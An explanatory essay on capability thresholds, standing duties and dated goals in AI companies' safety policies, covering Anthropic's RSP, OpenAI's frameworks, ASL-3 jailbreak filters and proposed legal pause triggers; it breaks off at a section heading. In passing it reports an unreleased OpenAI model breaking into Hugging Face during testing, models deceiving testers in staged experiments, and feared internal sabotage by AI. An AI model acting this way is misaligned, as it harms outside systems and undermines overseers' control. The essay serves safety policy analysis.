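# Capability thresholds and standing duties in AI companies' safety work

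## How capability thresholds and standing duties work

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which its developer owes stronger safeguards. Since 2023, most of the leading AI companies have published safety policies that rest on such thresholds. They typically promise that "if a model reaches this threshold, we will have these safeguards or hold back". This is a capability-triggered commitment, which many writers call an "if-then commitment". A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as a filter against misuse, protection against theft of the model, or monitoring of what the model does. Companies also take on standing duties, which apply all the time, whatever the models can do, and dated goals, which are published safety targets with a completion date and no link to capability.

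Suppose a company employs forty people on safety. It has publicly promised to finish a misuse filter and a set of anti-theft controls before any of its models can help a novice make a weapon. It has promised nothing about patching the research servers, reading the logs of AI agents working inside the company, or rehearsing the response to a break-in. A new model is due in eight weeks and the early tests look worrying. Most of the forty will work on the filter and the controls, because delays there would hold up the release, and that leaves fewer people for the patching, the logs and the rehearsal.

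Untriggered work, meaning safety work that no capability threshold calls for, may have to wait, and critics of thresholds fear that it usually will. But some triggered work also does the job of untriggered work. Anti-theft controls, for example, protect every model on the servers, including the harmless ones. A public promise may also win the safety team staff that it would not otherwise have got, in which case the team was not limited to forty people. Much depends on how companies combine these commitments.

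### The five parts of a capability-triggered commitment

A complete commitment has a threat model, a threshold, an evaluation, a required safeguard, and a consequence if the safeguard is missing. The usual example is helping a novice make a biological weapon, which is representative because every company that had published capability thresholds by the end of 2025 covered biological weapons in some form.

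The threat model is a plausible path from the AI model to severe harm. In this case, a person with some scientific training wants to make a known weapon, lacks the specialist knowledge, and gets it from the model. The threat model determines what the safeguards have to stop, so one about a foreign government would have led to different priorities. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, explains why Anthropic left theft by sophisticated insiders out of the relevant security standard in May 2025. Anthropic reasoned that the danger comes from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats all of the model's safeguards) is more likely to lead to that than a stolen copy.

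A capability threshold turns a threat scenario into a specific level of ability. Anthropic sets it at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The research organisation METR, which introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, compares several companies' wordings in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because each new model would add only a little compared with last month's models, so a company's models could become much more capable without ever reaching the threshold.

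Developers then run evaluations to determine whether a model is above or below the threshold. They ask the model biology questions and compare its answers with those of experts, and they run uplift trials, which measure how much better novices do with the model's help. The results are often inconclusive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. So in practice, a doubt that the company cannot dispel may be what triggers the commitment. Whether tests can raise that doubt early enough is a separate, hard problem.

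The company then needs the required safeguard. For the novice threshold, Anthropic requires ASL-3, a set of misuse and security protections that it activated in May 2025. ASL-3 includes classifiers that screen for dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming (attacks by friendly testers), bounties for people who find vulnerabilities, and controls against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A company can write this part as a list of controls or as a result to achieve. Anthropic began with lists but found them too rigid for future models. It now says a developer should be able to argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. This requirement stays useful for longer than a list, but it is harder to check, and Anthropic concedes that developers may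 differ greatly on what makes a good argument.

The last part is the consequence, without which the other four are only a plan that the company can postpone. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. It promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

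### What sets an obligation going

A company's duty may begin when a model has a dangerous ability, when the company releases a model, when a set date arrives, or when something goes wrong. Other duties apply at all times. The examples below come from the RSP and two OpenAI documents: the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the High and Critical levels, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

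| What starts the obligation | A real example |
|---|---|
| A capability | OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model at the High level |
| A model release | Anthropic publishes a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly |
| A date | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of the risk from its models, every three to six months |
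| An incident | OpenAI investigates critical safety incidents, responds to them and reports them externally |
| Nothing: it always applies | Anthropic keeps a channel through which staff can report suspected breaches of the RSP, anonymously if they wish |

Real obligations can combine the two types. The release example includes a capability test, since a release needs the extra analysis only if it advances capabilities. An obligation can also change from one type to the other. ASL-3 began as a capability-triggered commitment, but now that Anthropic has activated it, the company promises to keep protections at least as strong over time, which is in effect a standing duty.

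OpenAI's rule on monitoring its own training runs was prompted by an incident, but a capability threshold decides which models it covers. In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that monitoring had not been running on that model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for models above a certain general level of ability, during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. For those models, monitoring works like a standing duty, and it takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run them.

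This case shows the problem with waiting for incidents. An incident is a lagging indicator, which means it shows a change only after the change has happened. The model could break into another company's systems for some time before anyone at OpenAI had reason to write a rule about it.

### When the work is due, and how strict it must be

When a company ties a safeguard to a capability threshold, the threshold determines both how strict the safeguard must be and when it must be finished. The company could decide these separately, for example by basing the strength of its security on its models' capabilities but setting a calendar deadline for building it.

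In OpenAI's framework, a model that moves from High to Critical needs stronger protection and needs it sooner, because the safeguards must be in place during development. Anthropic has partly separated strictness from timing. Its thresholds still determine how strict the precautions should be. It recommends that developers take precautions against opportunistic theft for a model that could help novices. If a model could stand in for one of the few world-class specialists in designing new weapons, it recommends security roughly at the fourth level of the think tank RAND's scale, high enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to succeed. The timing of Anthropic's own work now comes largely from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of dated safety goals against which the company grades itself.

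Much of the disagreement over thresholds is only about timing. Someone can think capability is a poor guide to when work on safeguards should start and still a good measure of how much protection a model needs. The concern about timing is that safeguards take time to build. If new security controls take nine months and the company sees the threshold coming only six months ahead, the controls will be three months late even if work starts immediately. This is one reason to set thresholds early. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the most serious threats may take significant resources and lead time to address before a model is released. But setting a threshold years in advance gives a company no extra time unless work starts before tests show that a model has reached it.

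### Who uses thresholds now

The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more companies have joined since. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. It found none in the policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

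The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, holds that all such frameworks contain thresholds. The disagreement is mostly about the word "threshold", which the Forum also applies to limits based on the computing power used in training, the estimated probability and size of a harm, or particular outcomes a model might enable. It finds that capability thresholds are the most common kind because they are more closely tied to the danger than computing power is and are easier to measure than risk.

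Lawmakers have since adopted the idea of capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for signatories to define risk tiers in terms of capability, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

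METR's count predates the revisions of 2026, in which the three best-known frameworks moved in different directions.

Anthropic's RSP, at version 3.4 since July 2026, lists four thresholds: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage, and the automation of research. For each, the company sets out its own plans and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard on its own, arguing that if only one company paused, the least careful developers could set the pace. Reaching a threshold still triggers some duties. For example, if Anthropic concludes that a model can automate AI research to the degree the policy describes, and it publishes a Risk Report on that model with significant redactions, it must get the report externally reviewed.

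OpenAI still uses version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1. Two days later it released the model with stronger protections against harmful hacking, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This sequence shows all five parts of the commitment, including the burdensome last one.

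Yet the events of the same summer persuaded OpenAI that thresholds were not enough, and in August it said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would apply at a stage of work, regardless of what the latest test of dangerous abilities had found. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also arranges its safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release, with incident response alongside.

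Google DeepMind has kept thresholds and added earlier ones. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, now at version 3.1, centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels below them. According to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching a tracked level triggers proportionate assessment and mitigation before the risk becomes critical. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes applying safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level as part of its standard approach to development. This is a standing duty within a threshold framework, but it is hard to tell from the policy exactly how much work it requires of the company.

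### Three positions

Defenders of capability thresholds want companies to apply the strongest safeguards when a model reaches stated abilities, and to delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready. Others prefer dated goals and regular public reports on risk, as Anthropic now does for much of its own policy. Still others would rely mostly on standing duties, which apply whether or not a company's newest model is alarming. Few people hold only one of these views, and the frameworks just described combine all three.

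Advocates of thresholds, dated goals and standing duties disagree mostly about questions of fact. They disagree about whether a company can foresee a threshold early enough to build the safeguard, and whether the people responsible for safety work do it even when nothing has triggered it. They also disagree about how deadlines affect quality, since a safeguard finished on time may still be a poor one. Advocates of each position believe they have found a forcing function, an arrangement that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. Under thresholds, a release is held back. Under dated goals, the company's progress is graded publicly, and under standing duties, an inspector or auditor may turn up on any day. Most of the companies' promises are voluntary, so it matters which of these pressures still works when the company itself decides whether it has kept its word.

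## The case for tying safeguards to capability thresholds

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the original case for capability-triggered commitments, when the organisation was still called ARC Evals. The paper presents these commitments as a first step that safety-minded companies could take on their own, and warns that voluntary commitments will not adequately contain the risk. METR was comparing them with business as usual, in which a developer could claim to be cautious without ever saying what would make it stop. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, set out the argument more fully in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

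### Costs in proportion to danger

Strong safeguards are expensive. Filters make a model cost more to run and sometimes block honest users, and serious protection against theft hinders everyone who works with the model. A company that applied these safeguards to every model would spend much of the money on models that could not do great harm.

Karnofsky proposes a capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire. His example is a model that could advise someone with a college education but no relevant expertise so well that, with perhaps $50,000 and six months, they would have more than about a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and could store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer whose models fall short of the tripwire would have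 to do little beyond testing them. METR also considers models that could bring about human extinction. The protections these would need might be so far off that a company's policy should commit it to an indefinite pause.

How closely the burden of safeguards tracks the danger depends on how well capability predicts risk. The harm a model can do also depends on the world around it. Karnofsky points out that tight enough controls on DNA synthesis might make some weapons infeasible even for a person with expert advice. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that a company should in principle start from the amount of risk it will accept, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm, but that estimates of these are still too unreliable to guide decisions. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability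 thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. The Frontier Model Forum prefers capability thresholds for much the same reason.

Testing makes the match between safeguards and risk less exact. Most tests use tasks that are easier than making a real weapon, and a careful company acts when a model is only near the threshold. Both practices lead to safeguards on some models that are not dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, Karnofsky thought there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

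The burden also falls unevenly between developers. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can add a filter, but anyone can remove a filter from a model whose weights are public, so a company that publishes its weights may have to withhold them at the same threshold. Karnofsky doubts that every catastrophic risk serious enough to justify better security would also justify withholding weights.

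Even so, for the most expensive safeguards, roughly matching them to a model's capabilities is better than applying a uniform rule. The argument is much weaker for cheap safeguards such as patching servers, which companies can justify without a threshold.

### Agreement among people who disagree

In 2023 some people wanted a moratorium on AI development and others thought it was too early to worry. METR hoped that both groups could support a commitment to tie safeguards to capability thresholds. People who expect dangerous models next year would expect the commitment to produce serious safeguards next year, while people who expect them in thirty years, or never, would expect it to require some testing. Both could accept it without first agreeing on a forecast. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a commentary on METR's proposal, adds that even people who think the risk is very small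 should be able to agree on warning signs. Scholars later suggested a similar blueprint for governments, which would match possible conditions to policy responses in advance, and the newsletter Transformer noted the resemblance.

The agreement has to hold when the condition comes true, which is when people have the most reason to reinterpret it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause if AI systems showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since met that condition or come close, and the piece argues that companies should pause now, as though they had promised to.

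Perhaps people loosened their standard for what counts as dangerous once models met it, and a written commitment would have stopped them. But they may have learned that a model that deceives its testers in a staged experiment is less dangerous than it sounded in 2020, and then a written commitment would have bound them to a mistake. Since the 2020 commitment is hypothetical, the example cannot show whether writing it down would have helped.

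Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes a promise to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever capabilities outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures, and calls this perhaps the most notable part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). By 2026 Anthropic had dropped the idea that it would keep to such a standard alone. Agreeing in advance had made the promise possible, but wasn't enough to make it last.

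People who agree on the condition for safeguards can also disagree about what would prove it has been met. METR wanted evaluations that would catch early warning signs without constant false alarms, and admitted that nobody could be sure of building them. When test results are unclear, people worried about the risks want to act on suspicion while others want to wait, so their disagreement about the risks becomes a dispute about evaluations. Karnofsky conceded that the framework is unlikely to be conservative enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

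### The embarrassment of arriving unprepared

A company that publishes a threshold tells everyone which safeguard it will need and when. If it then builds a model that crosses the threshold without the safeguard, its staff, its rivals and the press can see that the safeguard is missing. Karnofsky thinks this pressure works even when the commitment has loopholes, because companies will go to some trouble to avoid falling short of a standard they have publicly linked to safety.

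Tying safeguards to capability thresholds should have much of its effect before a threshold is reached. A company that expects a dangerous ability in a certain number of years can plan back from that date and hire the people it will need. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, trust and safety, red-teaming and interpretability teams had all had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

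Reputation can also spread a practice from one company to another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

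Both pieces of evidence come from Anthropic, and both describe effort or interest, which may not produce a working safeguard. Shame can also fail as an incentive because the company usually decides for itself whether its model has crossed the threshold. It can avoid embarrassment by building the safeguard or by concluding that it doesn't need one yet, and that conclusion becomes more tempting the more a halt would hurt the company. Shame puts the least pressure on the least careful developers, because nobody can shame a company for missing a threshold it never published.

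### Conditions that outsiders can check

It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to be careful, because the company can describe almost any conduct as careful. METR therefore asks companies to put each part of the commitment in writing and to explain how others can verify that they are keeping it. Outsiders can then check specific facts, such as whether the company ran the test and whether the safeguard was working on the day the model came out.

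A policy can contain a threshold and still leave those questions open. When Karnofsky compared the early policies in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had tied particular safeguards to particular levels of ability. Google DeepMind's policy made clear when the company had to act, but let it choose the safeguards case by case. The company said it planned to be more specific later.

Even under a well-written policy, outsiders can check whether a company followed its procedure more easily than they can check what the model can do. Letting novices try to make weapons with a model's help would settle whether it helps them, but nobody can do that safely. Real tests range from laboratory exercises with harmless substitutes down to simple quizzes. A model may do badly because the testers prompted it badly, or do well because it had memorised similar questions, and readers can't tell from a published score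 whether either happened.

A specific condition gives external auditors something to check, but it doesn't give them the access they need to check it properly. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky thought the long-run success of if-then commitments would probably depend on whether qualified external auditors appeared, and some now have. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic now has evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture inside the company, with access like an employee's.

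### What the ASL-3 deployment standard produced

The ASL-3 deployment standard, the half of ASL-3 that guards against misuse, provides the best evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. It requires Anthropic to make it very hard for anyone, even people who use jailbreaks, to get help from Claude models with chemical, biological and similar weapons.

That is difficult partly because it takes work from so many people. Researchers had to develop better filters. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap to run, and adjust them whenever the filters changed. Other staff helped customers whose innocent requests had been blocked and decided on requests for exemptions. Anthropic also had to work with the partners that offer Claude on their own platforms, so that those versions ran the same filters under the same rules. These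 people reported to different managers, had other urgent work, and did not all agree about what was dangerous.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, believes the company would not have reached this level of protection without a very similar policy. He thinks that only some people would otherwise have made protection a priority, and the result would have been weak because many things have to go right at once. The RSP made the goal common knowledge. An executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, met regularly with people across departments and took part in decisions that might weaken the protections. Researchers prioritized the filters largely because the RSP created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

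The pressure continued after Anthropic activated ASL-3. The company had written a report explaining why its safeguards met the standard. When someone proposed loosening them, colleagues often pointed out that the next update would have to explain the change.

Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers. They learn from examples generated from a written set of rules about what is allowed. Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong, Jesse Mu and colleagues tested them in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks on an early version, no tester found a universal jailbreak that drew out nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In automated tests, an improved version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to under 5%. Its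 refusal rate for ordinary requests was less than half a percentage point higher than an unguarded model's, and it required about a quarter more computation. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration, one participant found a universal jailbreak within a week.

Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei, Zihan Wang and colleagues described a successor that was far cheaper to run in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). It refused only about one in 2,000 requests in real traffic and held up well through about 1,700 hours of attacks. Cost is the usual reason for not using a safeguard, but once Anthropic had to run the filters, it had a strong reason to make them cheaper.

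This is one case at one company, and the main account of its cause comes from Karnofsky, who helped invent the policy. We also can't observe what Anthropic would have done without an RSP. OpenAI has built safeguards against biological misuse too, but it also had a threshold policy, so it doesn't show what a company would do without one. Still, the timing supports Karnofsky's account. The first paper appeared in January 2025, four months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so the company was doing the work before any model had triggered the requirement. Karnofsky also later led the rewrite that replaced much of the old policy, so he is not a defender of it.

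He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The classifiers give strong protection on a narrow set of topics, and the same effort might have provided moderate protection on many more. He has more doubts about the security half of ASL-3. So the threshold got Anthropic to finish a hard project that involved most of the company, but whether it was the right project depended on how well the people who wrote the policy had guessed.

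### Triggers written into law

METR hoped from the start that companies' policies would be practice for regulation. In 2024 Karnofsky sketched a timeline in which companies would test their commitments, auditors and formal standards would follow, and in about two years lawmakers might have something practical enough to enact.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published at roughly that time, argues that transparency laws are no longer sufficient and proposes further legislation. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the proposed framework would require independent safety testing and let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

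In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. In November he discussed two ways for the law to do this. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or stop them from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds until their safety and security have improved to match. Johnson reported that Amodei is open to both but more enthusiastic about the second, because it creates incentives to build safer technology.

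Suppose the law requires a company to pause when it reaches a threshold and lets it continue once its own safeguards are good enough. Company A reaches the threshold in January and company B in March. If A began building its safeguards a year earlier, it may lose only a few weeks. If B put them off, it has to stop while A pulls ahead. Finishing safeguards early is then the quickest way to a more capable model. A limit on computing power wouldn't create this incentive, because it would slow both companies no matter when they finished their safeguards.

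A law also deals with the main objection to voluntary triggers, that a lone company will not stop while its rivals carry on. METR foresaw this problem in 2023 and suggested an escape clause. A developer that thought its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation, might continue in some circumstances if it told its staff, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. The clause is honest, but it makes the halt least dependable when competition is fiercest. Even short delays put a company at a disadvantage. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

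*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a more limited unilateral pause, in which a company stops training frontier models, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. That limits the loss, but the company still has to pause first without knowing whether others will follow.

With a legal trigger, no company has to volunteer to pause. A rival can catch up while the leader waits, but it cannot pass the threshold until it has adequate safeguards of its own. A company also cannot quietly rewrite the condition when it becomes inconvenient. Amodei suggests that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted, which would take the decision away from the company with the most to lose from pausing.

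The protection against being overtaken covers only domestic competitors. Amodei opposes a general stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and a foreign developer could also gain ground during a narrower pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He prefers limits on computing power to pauses that depend on safeguards. He supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to avoid them.

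Those judgments are harder to make if the law states its trigger as an amount of harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported on a confidential draft from October, under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An official applying that rule would have to predict what a model will do once people use it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds because such predictions are unreliable.

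## The case for replacing threshold commitments with dated goals and regular risk reports

In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped invent capability-triggered commitments, argued that a company should stop basing its own safety plan on them. He had pushed for this change inside Anthropic for about a year and led the rewrite that became version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). He gives an unusually detailed account of working under such a policy, but he is also defending his employer and his own work.

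He still believes that a public promise can get a company to do hard safety work, and his main evidence is the misuse filters that Anthropic built for ASL-3. But he objects to how the old RSP set its targets. It set a capability threshold, specified the safeguards meant to keep the risk low once a model crossed it, and made those safeguards the company's own obligation. The targets were not based on what the company could build in time, or on whether the same people could reduce risk more by doing something else.

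### Model weights and the "unsexy" side of security

When Anthropic activated the security half of ASL-3, it described more than 100 controls to protect a model's weights, mainly from sophisticated non-state attackers. Many were good practice for any careful company, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights and allowing only approved software on staff computers.

Egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, were more unusual. If the weights take up a terabyte and the limit is a gigabyte an hour, a thief who had already broken in would need about six weeks to copy the whole model, and the security team would have that long to notice. This works because the weights are so large, so it does much less against an intruder who wants a short document or to tamper with a training run.

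Karnofsky thinks the egress controls were a reasonable bet, and he credits the RSP with getting Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster. But he worries that the focus on a few measures for protecting weights led the company to put too little into the "unsexy" side of security, meaning the many small improvements that make a company harder to attack, whatever the attacker is after. He takes some of the blame, since he had emphasised the security of weights himself.

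He gives no figures for how much work was lost this way, so the claim rests on his judgement. Anthropic's later choices support it somewhat. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap includes a broad programme of security improvements called "Leveling up across the board", which Anthropic (2026) justifies by saying that security depends on the weakest link. In May 2026, a year after activating ASL-3, the company delayed part of a more experimental security project by four and a half months to speed up the broad programme. So it thought the basic work was the better use of its resources.

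It is less clear that the threshold caused the imbalance. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of RSP updates, the company's October 2024 plans for ASL-3 already included routine work such as patching staff computers, keeping an inventory of software and collecting security logs in one place. If that work later received less attention than egress controls, part of the reason may be how managers set priorities, which they can also do badly under a dated goal. Setting the egress limits also required Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems, which it says made it better at detecting and responding to attacks.

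Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it required preventing even a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees, and he believes the company probably met that weaker requirement even without egress controls.

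Anthropic settled the question just before the standard took effect. Version 2.2 of the RSP, effective May 14, 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working under a state's control. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. In its log, Anthropic describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote. It announced ASL-3 on May 22, eight days after the change took effect (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

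The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives reasons other than the argument that jailbreaks matter more than theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they make little difference to the risk. The standard also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic mainly feared that these models would sabotage the company from inside, which they could do without anyone stealing the weights.

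These reasons may be sound, but they would have been just as sound a year earlier, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic corrected a rule that was too strict or weakened it to match the protections it had ready. Capability-triggered commitments make such doubts likely because, when a model is ready for release and a safeguard isn't, a company can reword the requirement much faster than it can improve its security.

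### Why preparation for ASL-4 stalled

ASL-4 was to be the next set of protections. Anthropic had never defined it in detail, but staff generally understood that the company would have to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers, and perhaps make its filters withstand them too. Anthropic would need these stronger protections once a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons or dramatically speed up AI research. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching that point within two years.

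Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then. The company could pause development, possibly for years, or restrict its models tightly enough to have much the same effect. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) cites RAND, which describes the highest level on its security scale as "currently not possible" and expects companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

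Work on ASL-4 lacked the urgency that had gone into ASL-3. A team working on the ASL-3 filters could see that each improvement brought it closer to finishing, but nobody preparing for ASL-4 could see such progress. Karnofsky describes two unattractive options. Anthropic could try "Hail Marys", long-shot projects that might produce very strong protection but would probably waste a lot of effort. Or it could improve its security bit by bit and hope that a government-imposed pause or slower AI progress would delay the requirement. Anthropic could also have defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

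Defenders of capability-triggered commitments can reply that a company that cannot build the safeguard should stop, as METR originally proposed. The lack of any route to ASL-4 without a pause counts against the old policy only if a pause by one company would be a mistake.

Karnofsky believes that it usually would be. He says some of Anthropic's rivals would see a pause as an opportunity. He also expects a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". The evidence on biological weapons has been ambiguous in this way since Anthropic activated ASL-3, partly because laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the results come in.

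Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop during this period, when it had little chance of persuading anyone else to stop too. Karnofsky thinks stopping would have made the company look deluded and made it easier for rivals to raise money and recruit staff. He adds that a call for everyone to stop is more credible from a company in the lead. He does not rule out a unilateral pause, and he has privately written down circumstances that might justify one, but he doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

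### Pressure to judge models below the threshold

The prospect of a forced pause also affected how Anthropic assessed its own models. Its policy would require it to pause or slow down if it concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky expected this to damage the company greatly, with little benefit to the public. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

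An employee's admission of this is more credible because it gives critics something to use against his company. But his argument also depends on the admission, and he names no model that Anthropic misjudged. The company's log shows that its judgements were uncertain enough for pressure to sway them. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It said that such judgements were becoming harder and were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a sabotage risk report on the model, even though its finding meant that the policy didn't require one.

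Removing the consequence is one way to relieve the pressure, and letting somebody else make the judgement is another. Anthropic says in RSP 3.0 that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. So Karnofsky's experience is strong evidence against letting a company judge whether it has triggered its own pause, but weaker evidence against thresholds that an outside body enforces.

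### What makes a target work

Karnofsky concluded from this history that a public target drives useful work when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A robustly beneficial target will still look like a good use of people's time if circumstances change. The targets in the old RSP met the first two criteria unevenly.

| Target | Ambitious? | Achievable? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that resist jailbreaks on weapons topics | Yes | Yes, as it turned out |
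| ASL-3 security, leaving out sophisticated insiders | Not very | Yes |
| ASL-3 security, including sophisticated insiders | Yes | Not in the time available |
| Protection against states at the higher levels | Yes | Not close |

Karnofsky is unsure that even the filters pass the third test. He compares choosing a target to running a five-kilometre race, in which he runs faster when trying to beat his personal record than when trying to beat the world record.

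He had gone along with the earlier approach because he assumed that companies knew what they could achieve and would refuse to promise more. He also thought that some safeguards that looked impossible might become possible, and that people could work something out later if they didn't. He did not expect everyone to treat the first version as a set of firm promises that Anthropic could hardly revise.

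Under Karnofsky's rule, a company chooses its goals by what it can achieve, so it may meet every one of them while its models become much more dangerous. He accepts this because he doesn't believe that any voluntary policy can keep the risk low, and he wants the most risk reduction that a company can get for a given amount of harm to its business. He fears that very expensive safeguards with modest benefits would turn people against safety work, or lead staff to satisfy only the letter of a rule they thought unreasonable. Someone who sees a safety policy mainly as a limit on how much risk a company may impose will find his rule inadequate, however much safety work it produces.

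### How version 3 divides the old policy

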